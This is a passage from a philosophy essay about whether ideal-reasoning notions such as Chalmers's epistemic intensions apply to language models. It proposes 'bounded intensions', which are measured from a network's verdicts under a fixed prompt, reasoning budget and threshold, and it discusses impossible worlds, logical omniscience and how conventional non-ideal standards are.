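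David Papineau replies that teleosemantics is like the theory that water is H₂O. As the forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* summarises it, such a theory has to account for the real world, and an imaginary liquid that behaves just like water doesn't refute it. This is a reasonable defence against an objection that relies on a creature that would need a miracle to exist, but the case of the two companies only requires them to make the same choices for different reasons. A teleosemanticist can accept that the companies' networks differ in content, but must then give up the claim that epistemic intensions are narrow.

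Chalmers could try to keep that claim by including the training history in the scenarios, as before. This works only if the networks defer to their training, for example by using "correct" to mean "whatever my training was meant to reward". We can't assume they do this with every word.

### The network's own standards

We could avoid appealing to history by counting an inference as good for a network if the network endorses it on review. A network that never carries may still endorse the rule "if a column adds up to 10 or more, carry the 1". If it does, 28 is the wrong answer to "19 + 19" by its own standards. We can then identify the mistake without consulting the network's developers or assuming that every sum it produces shows what it means.

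The proposal also allows for differences between concepts. If a cook's network considers the botanist's argument and still denies that a tomato is a fruit, that verdict holds for the network's concept of fruit.

Hofweber and colleagues define credence for a language model in a way that we can use to measure endorsement. They ask the model whether *p* is the case, and add up the probabilities of all the replies that assent, such as "yes" and "indeed". They do the same for replies that dissent, and ignore the rest. The model's credence in *p* is

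assent / (assent + dissent).

Suppose we ask a network whether a certain inference is correct, and it assigns 45% probability to assent, 15% to dissent and 40% to evasive replies. Leaving out the evasive replies, its credence that the inference is correct is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75. If the question and the list of replies are fixed, this number depends only on the weights and architecture.

The list of replies relies on some prior interpretation, because we have to know that the network's "yes" means yes. Hofweber and colleagues also have to decide whether "I am quite sure that *p*" counts as assent (they would leave it out). They say that the method doesn't work for models that have learned to lie.

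Endorsements can also conflict. If the network has a credence of 0.75 that there is fruit in the bowl and 0.4 that there isn't, the two add up to 1.15 instead of 1. Norms of coherence require a change, but they don't determine which number to change. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson found in early experiments that self-training could make models better at adjusting their degrees of belief to new evidence. But self-training changes the weights, so the result shows what a successor network would accept. The outcome of a review that leaves the weights unchanged may depend on the wording of the question, as the network's corrections to its sums did.

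Some networks would also endorse their mistakes. Suppose a network answers 28 to 19 + 19 because it fails to carry, and it rejects the rule for carrying. Its own standards then give us no reason to count 28 as an error. But if "+" means addition, 28 seems to be an error whether or not the network approves of it. Deferring to the network is much more plausible for "fruit", because speakers have some say in what their own words apply to.

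One could therefore combine the norms of logic and arithmetic, which hold for any thinker, with the network's own standards for applying other words. This would correct the bad sums without correcting the cook's network. But to apply it, we have to know that the network's "+" means addition and not some other operation.

The table shows how the four sources do on the four tests.

| Source of the norms | Fixes every verdict | Separates errors from competence | Doesn't presuppose content | Uses no external facts |
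|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary norms | Yes, if there are enough of them | Yes, once we know what the words mean | No, if the norms depend on meaning | Yes |
| Best interpretation | No, since many interpretations tie | Only for errors that clash with the rest of what the network says | Yes, except for basic concepts | Only if it ignores history and surroundings |
| Training | No, since training covers finitely many cases | Yes, where training rewarded the right answers | Largely | No |
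| The network's own standards | No, since endorsements can conflict | Only for errors that the network would disown | No, since we must know what counts as assent | Yes, with a fixed question |

### Does a system have to be a thinker first?

Hofweber and colleagues call something *arational* if norms of rationality don't apply to it at all. A toaster is arational, so it isn't being irrational when it burns the bread. An *irrational* thinker is subject to the norms and breaks them. If networks are arational, there is no such thing as ideal reasoning for a network.

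The best argument that norms of ideal reasoning require a thinker starts from why they apply to us. Hofweber and colleagues argue that our beliefs should be consistent because they aim to represent a world that contains no contradictions. The goal of a network trained only to predict text is to match its data, and internet text is full of contradictions. If such a network produces "19 + 19 = 28" in one context and "19 + 19 = 38" in another, it may be matching its data well. We can accuse it of bad reasoning only if its goal was to get the sum right.

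Many philosophers hold that being subject to certain norms is part of what makes a state a belief. Hernandez Flowerman argues that if they are right, the way language models are built prevents them from having beliefs.

This requirement would create a problem even for norms that hold necessarily. Suppose "don't believe contradictions" applies to every possible believer. If Hofweber and colleagues are right, whether a network is a believer can depend on why its developers chose the training text. The norm would then apply to only one of our two companies' networks, even though their weights are identical.

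The best case against the requirement is that epistemic intensions need only facts about which conclusions follow from which premises. A textbook doesn't think, but a sum printed in it can be wrong and can be proved wrong, and the same is true of a sum that a network produces. Chalmers's remark that little depends on the word "ought" fits this view. Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, argues that belief has no special norms, and that any genuine requirements on what we believe come from more general values, such as moral or personal ones. If he is right, there are no special norms of belief for a network to lack by not being a thinker.

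Chalmers also offers substitutes for belief that don't require a mind. A thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of making it 70, in a sense that helps explain what it does. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers similarly treats language models as "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs". In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) objects that even ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about its user. The difference between ELIZA and a modern model doesn't seem to Congdon to be just one of degree.

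Where to draw the line may depend partly on our purposes. *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI* (2026) compares language models to unfamiliar cultures, whose strange behaviour social scientists have long struggled to interpret. It recommends a pragmatic approach to deciding when a model is irrational and when we can better explain its behaviour in non-rational terms. This approach may be good for explaining behaviour, but if it also decided which norms determine content, an epistemic intension would depend partly on what the people studying the network wanted to explain.

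The case against requiring a thinker seems stronger for the sentences themselves, because whether one sentence follows from another doesn't depend on who wrote them. But the textbook's sum is wrong only because its authors and readers use "+" to mean addition. A proof can't supply meaning for a network as those people do for the textbook.

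## What can be defined without ideal reasoning?

Each definition of ideal reasoning we have tried repeats some of the network's errors or needs something that the weights don't supply. We could instead give up the ideal and describe the content of a network's sentences using only the verdicts it actually reaches. Chalmers offers two ways to do this in part.

### Ramsey intensions and short descriptions

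Chalmers suggests evaluating "water is XYZ" at a scenario by asking "if this scenario is actual, is water XYZ?" We accept the scenario hypothetically and see what it is rational to conclude. This is the *Ramsey test* for conditionals, named after Frank Ramsey, so Chalmers suggests calling the function from scenarios to these answers a *Ramsey intension*. Its definition doesn't mention apriority, so followers of W. V. Quine, who reject that notion, can use it. Chalmers still thinks the definition in terms of apriority is more fundamental.

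Ramsey intensions and epistemic intensions are very similar, but Chalmers says they arguably differ in some cases. The case of John, who may have taken the drug that ruins people's arithmetic, seems to be one. At a scenario where he has taken it, the epistemic intension of "57 + 65 = 122" is still true, but the Ramsey intension isn't, because he ought to doubt the sum. If a network learned about its own errors and sensibly hedged, its Ramsey intensions would be affected in the same way.

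Chalmers's other shortcut is to replace the canonical description with a partial one, such as "The only bowl contains just a tomato." A partial description is often enough to settle whether a thought is true. Like the XYZ prompt, this one leaves gaps, but it fits in the context window.

Both shortcuts still rely on norms. The Ramsey test depends on what it is *rational* to conclude, and a partial description has to settle the question *rationally*. If a network never carries when adding, we still need a norm to establish that 38 is the rational answer to "19 + 19". To avoid the ideal completely, we have to use the conclusions the network actually draws.

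### Defining a bounded intension

A *bounded intension* is a function from scenario descriptions to a network's verdicts under one stated procedure and budget. We can define it using the following:

- *w* is the weights and architecture.
- *S* is a sentence.
- *d* is a description that fits in the context window.
- *π* is a procedure, which fixes the prompt, the decoding rule and the other settings that procedural idealization needed. It also includes a threshold *t* of at least 50%.
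- *b* is a reasoning budget.

We give the network *d* and ask whether *S* is true. Each run ends with "true", "false" or some other text. The value of *B*(*S*, *d*, *π*, *b*) for the network *w* is then:

- **true** if the probability of "true" is above *t*
- **false** if the probability of "false" is above *t*
- **no verdict** otherwise.

"No verdict" doesn't mean that the sentence is indeterminate in Chalmers's sense. The network may simply need a larger budget.

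If the network answers immediately with a single token, we can read the probability of each answer from one forward pass. If it reasons for 1,000 tokens first, the weights and the procedure still fix these probabilities, but nobody could calculate them by summing over every text the network might write, so we have to estimate them by running the network many times.

### One sentence at two budgets

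Suppose we test the sentence "there is fruit in the bowl" with three descriptions, in which the bowl contains only an apple, only a tomato or only a stick of rhubarb. We run the network 100 times for each description at each budget. The numbers in the table are invented, and those for the tomato match our earlier example.

| Only item in the bowl | Budget | "True" | "False" | Verdict if *t* = 50% | Verdict if *t* = 75% | Verdict if *t* = 90% |
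|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | None | 99 | 1 | true | true | true |
| Apple | 1,000 tokens | 97 | 3 | true | true | true |
| Tomato | None | 40 | 60 | false | none | none |
| Tomato | 1,000 tokens | 80 | 20 | true | true | none |
| Rhubarb | None | 78 | 22 | true | true | none |
| Rhubarb | 1,000 tokens | 30 | 70 | false | none | none |

With a threshold of 50%, the network classifies the items as a cook would if the network answers immediately, accepting rhubarb and rejecting the tomato. After 1,000 tokens, it classifies them as a botanist would. The same weights therefore give the sentence two bounded intensions, which agree only about the apple.

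At a threshold of 90%, the two budgets agree about all three items, but only because the network no longer has a verdict on the tomato or the rhubarb. We could always make procedures agree by raising the threshold until almost no verdicts were left.

Results near a threshold also depend on luck. If the probability of a "true" answer for rhubarb is 78%, about a quarter of batches of 100 runs will contain 75 or fewer "true" answers, and a tester who relied on one of those batches would record no verdict. With 10,000 runs, this would almost never happen.

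### What we lose

Epistemic intensions conform to logic, so if two sentences are true at a scenario, their conjunction is too. Bounded intensions don't guarantee this, even if the network never contradicts itself within a run. Suppose one bowl contains a tomato and another contains a cucumber, and the network accepts "there is fruit in this bowl" 80% of the time for each. If it judges the bowls independently, it will accept "there is fruit in both bowls" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of runs. With a threshold of 75%, both sentences are true, but there is no verdict on their conjunction. Under a higher threshold, the same problem arises for longer conjunctions. If the network accepts each of 100 independent sentences 99% of the time, it will accept all of them in about 37% of runs.

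*The Nature of Epistemic Space* already describes this drawback. It notes that we may want scenarios for non-ideal reasoners to verify two sentences without verifying their conjunction, since otherwise each scenario would probably verify all the logical consequences of whatever it verifies.

A sentence is a priori exactly when its epistemic intension is true at every scenario, and Chalmers regards this as close to a matter of definition. This equivalence also fails for bounded intensions, in both directions. "19 + 19 = 38" is a priori, but if the network never carries when it adds, the sentence's bounded intension may be false for every description. In the other direction, "Canberra is the capital of Australia" isn't a priori, but the network will probably accept it for every description of a fruit bowl, because it has learned the fact and nothing in the description conflicts with it.

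Finally, a sentence no longer has a single intension. Different budgets and prompts can produce different functions, as in the tomato and rhubarb examples. Different descriptions of the same situation can also get different verdicts, as in the woodchuck and groundhog example, because a bounded intension's input is whatever words we put in the prompt.

### What we gain

Anyone with the weights can measure a bounded intension, or at least estimate it as precisely as their resources allow. Once we specify the settings, it depends only on the weights and architecture, so identical networks share it regardless of who trained them. Researchers could run the same test before and after further training to check whether the training changed how a network applies "fruit".

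Bounded intensions can also distinguish between mathematical truths, which all have the same epistemic intension. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, a network may accept the easy theorems and reach no verdict on the hard ones. *The Nature of Epistemic Space* similarly suggests using less idealized intensions to capture the difference between trivial and informative truths. According to the paper, there is probably a spectrum of these intensions, with different ones useful for different purposes and no single correct one.

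However, the definition applies to any program that outputs "true" or "false". A program that always answers "true" has a stable bounded intension for every sentence. Stable verdicts are therefore not enough to show that a network understands a sentence or that the sentence has any content. Bounded intensions also include a network's systematic errors as well as its correct answers.

### Scenarios for imperfect reasoners

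Philosophers have looked for something between ideal reasoning and a bare record of answers, to model reasoners who reliably make easy inferences but miss hard ones. In the standard model of knowledge, somebody knows a sentence if it is true at every world that might be actual for all they know. If all these worlds are logically consistent, every logical truth holds at all of them, so everybody knows every logical truth. This is the problem of *logical omniscience*.

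One remedy is to add *impossible worlds*, which contain contradictions that the reasoner hasn't noticed. We could then rule out a sentence only if a reasoner can refute it within a certain number of steps, or only if it is obviously false. But suitable worlds are hard to build. If every set of sentences counts as a world, the model no longer requires the reasoner to make even the easiest inferences.

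Bjerring, in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, proves that this difficulty is unavoidable if every world is complete, meaning that for each sentence it contains either that sentence or its negation. Bjerring calls an inconsistency *blatant* if a reasoner can derive an explicit contradiction from it in at most one step of logic, and *subtle* if it takes more. We would like a model to include subtly impossible worlds and exclude blatantly impossible ones. For example, consider a world that contains these sentences:

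1. It is Sunday.
2. It is raining.
3. If it is Sunday, then if it is raining, the match is off.
4. The match is not off.

It takes two steps to reach a contradiction. We infer "if it is raining, the match is off" from sentences 1 and 3, and then use sentence 2 to infer that the match is off, which contradicts sentence 4. So the four sentences are only subtly inconsistent. But a complete world must also contain either this conditional or its negation. If it contains the conditional, we can combine that with sentence 2 to contradict sentence 4 in one step. If it contains the negation, we can contradict that in one step from sentences 1 and 3. The world is blatantly impossible in both cases.

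Bjerring's proof generalizes this. A complete world is consistent in propositional logic if it follows two rules:

- It contains "not A" exactly when it doesn't contain A.
- It contains "if A, then B" exactly when it doesn't contain A or does contain B.

An inconsistent world must therefore break one of the rules somewhere, and there two or three of its sentences are jointly inconsistent, which one step of reasoning can show. So every complete impossible world is blatantly impossible. If we exclude these worlds, our reasoners are logically omniscient, and if we include them, we are again modelling reasoners who may fail at the simplest logic. Letting reasoners take a few more steps doesn't help, because that only makes more inconsistencies count as blatant.

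The proof also suggests a way to test networks. Suppose we ask a network about some sentences and all of their parts, using the same description each time, and it gives a definite verdict on each. If the verdicts are inconsistent in propositional logic, some group of at most three will already be inconsistent. A tester could therefore check consistency by looking only at groups of that size, without searching for a long proof. The test doesn't show which verdict is wrong, and it doesn't apply where the network gives no verdict.

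### Worlds with gaps

Bjerring's result still allows *partial* worlds, which don't settle every question. The four sentences about the match could form a world that leaves "if it is raining, the match is off" unsettled. But Bjerring points out that worlds can't be too partial, since even a minimally rational reasoner should accept obvious logical truths such as "if A, then A". In *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, Bjerring and Skipper also criticize existing models that use impossible worlds, and propose a dynamic model for agents who are logically competent but not logically omniscient.

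Jago is more optimistic about impossible worlds. In *Logical Information and Epistemic Space*, he ranks them by how many inferences it takes to reach a basic absurdity, such as 0 = 1 or a round square. A world can then count as a scenario if its contradiction takes many inferences to reach, though there is no sharp cutoff. In *The Problem of Rational Knowledge* (2013), he develops the idea using worlds with gaps and explicitly disagrees with Bjerring's pessimism. There he defines the rank of an impossible world as the size of the smallest proof that it is contradictory. By this measure, inferring A from "A and B" has size 2, inferring B from A and "if A, then B" has size 3, and inferring "not A and not B" from "not (A or B)" has size 7. If we count inferences up to size 5 as trivial, the first two are trivial and the last isn't.

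A chain of trivial inferences can lead to a conclusion that isn't trivial, so someone who knows the premises but not the conclusion must have missed a trivial step. Jago compares this to a party guest who keeps taking sweets. At some point the guest becomes greedy, but we can't say when. He argues that rational people fail to know some trivial consequences of what they know, but that no particular failure of this kind is determinate.

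For a network, we could find a definite answer by testing each step of the chain and seeing where the verdicts first fall below the threshold. Jago's ranking may be a poor guide to what a network will do, though this doesn't refute him, because his ranking concerns what a rational agent should notice and isn't meant to describe psychology. The models that Gema and colleagues tested sometimes miscounted an apple and an orange because of irrelevant numbers in the prompt, although the counting was trivial. We have to measure the network to predict mistakes like these.

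### Standards that rest on convention

Nothing about the network makes 75% a better threshold than 80%, or 1,000 tokens a better budget than 2,000. Carr argues in *Why Ideal Epistemology?* that all standards for non-ideal reasoning are arbitrary in a similar way. People ought to do the best they can, and what they "can" do depends on which facts we treat as fixed. For example, Kerry ought to return her library books by six o'clock. But given that it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Standards for ideal reasoning treat none of the reasoner's cognitive limits as fixed, while non-ideal standards treat some as fixed.

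Carr finds no principled way to choose which limits to treat as fixed. We tend to excuse people for forgetting things or calculating slowly, but not for being biased or overrating their own driving. Yet both kinds of failing are widespread, and people can reduce both with effort. Carr concludes that the choice depends on convention or context. The same difficulty arises for networks. We might excuse a network for running out of context window and criticize it for never carrying digits when it adds, but it is less clear whether to excuse it when irrelevant numbers change its answer.

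Carr also argues that convention affects which inferences we accept. *Fictional Lagrange* is an imaginary mathematician who infers directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic that every whole number is the sum of four squares. This inference can never lead from truths to a falsehood, but most of us would call it a lucky guess. Carr, drawing on work by the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci, argues that we evaluate one another's reasoning so that we can trust what other people tell us. This requires a community to agree on a small set of rules that its members can manage. Many sets would work equally well, so the choice is a convention.

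A network that reliably gives correct answers in a single pass, with no written steps, is rather like Fictional Lagrange. If our standards accept only steps that people can follow, we will treat its answers as guesses. A bounded intension records the answers without assessing how the network reached them.

Carr doesn't take this as an objection to studying non-ideal reasoning, but she thinks a complete, predictive theory of it must include a theory of the ideal, facts about our cognitive limits, and facts about which conventions we have adopted. This seems right for a theory that predicts when people will call one another irrational. Predicting a network's verdicts requires much less. If meteorologists define a rainy day as one with at least a millimetre of rain, their forecasts can be right or wrong even though another cut-off would have served as well. Similarly, we can specify a threshold,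 a prompt and a budget and then predict how often the network will answer "true". Anyone who prefers other settings can repeat the measurement with them. The predictions may fail for users whose prompts are very different from ours, which is a reason to test prompts like theirs, but those tests don't require an ideal either.

The philosopher Daniel Greco defends a similar attitude to models of belief. As Thorstad explains in *Idealization in epistemology*, a review of Greco's book of the same name, Greco recommends using a patchwork of imperfect models and choosing between them by good judgement rather than by a master theory. For example, David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran east to west, that a nearby railway ran north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Greco would model Lewis with one consistent set of beliefs to explain what he did about the street, and a different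 consistent set to explain what he did about the railway.

Thorstad replies that many readers will find this hard to accept. If there is a fact about what Lewis believed, we should hope for something better than two contradictory descriptions. Bounded intensions avoid the contradiction, because "false with no reasoning" and "true after 1,000 tokens" can both correctly describe the same network. But if there is a fact about what the network means by "fruit", we can't identify it just from a list of the network's answers at each budget.

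Thorstad also thinks that Greco's approach becomes harder to apply when we want to evaluate someone's attitudes rather than use a model to guide our own deliberation. Bounded intensions have a similar limitation. A supermarket that used our network to sort its stock could predict from the table that the network would usually put tomatoes with the fruit after 1,000 tokens of reasoning and with the vegetables if it answered immediately, but it couldn't determine from the table which placement was a mistake.
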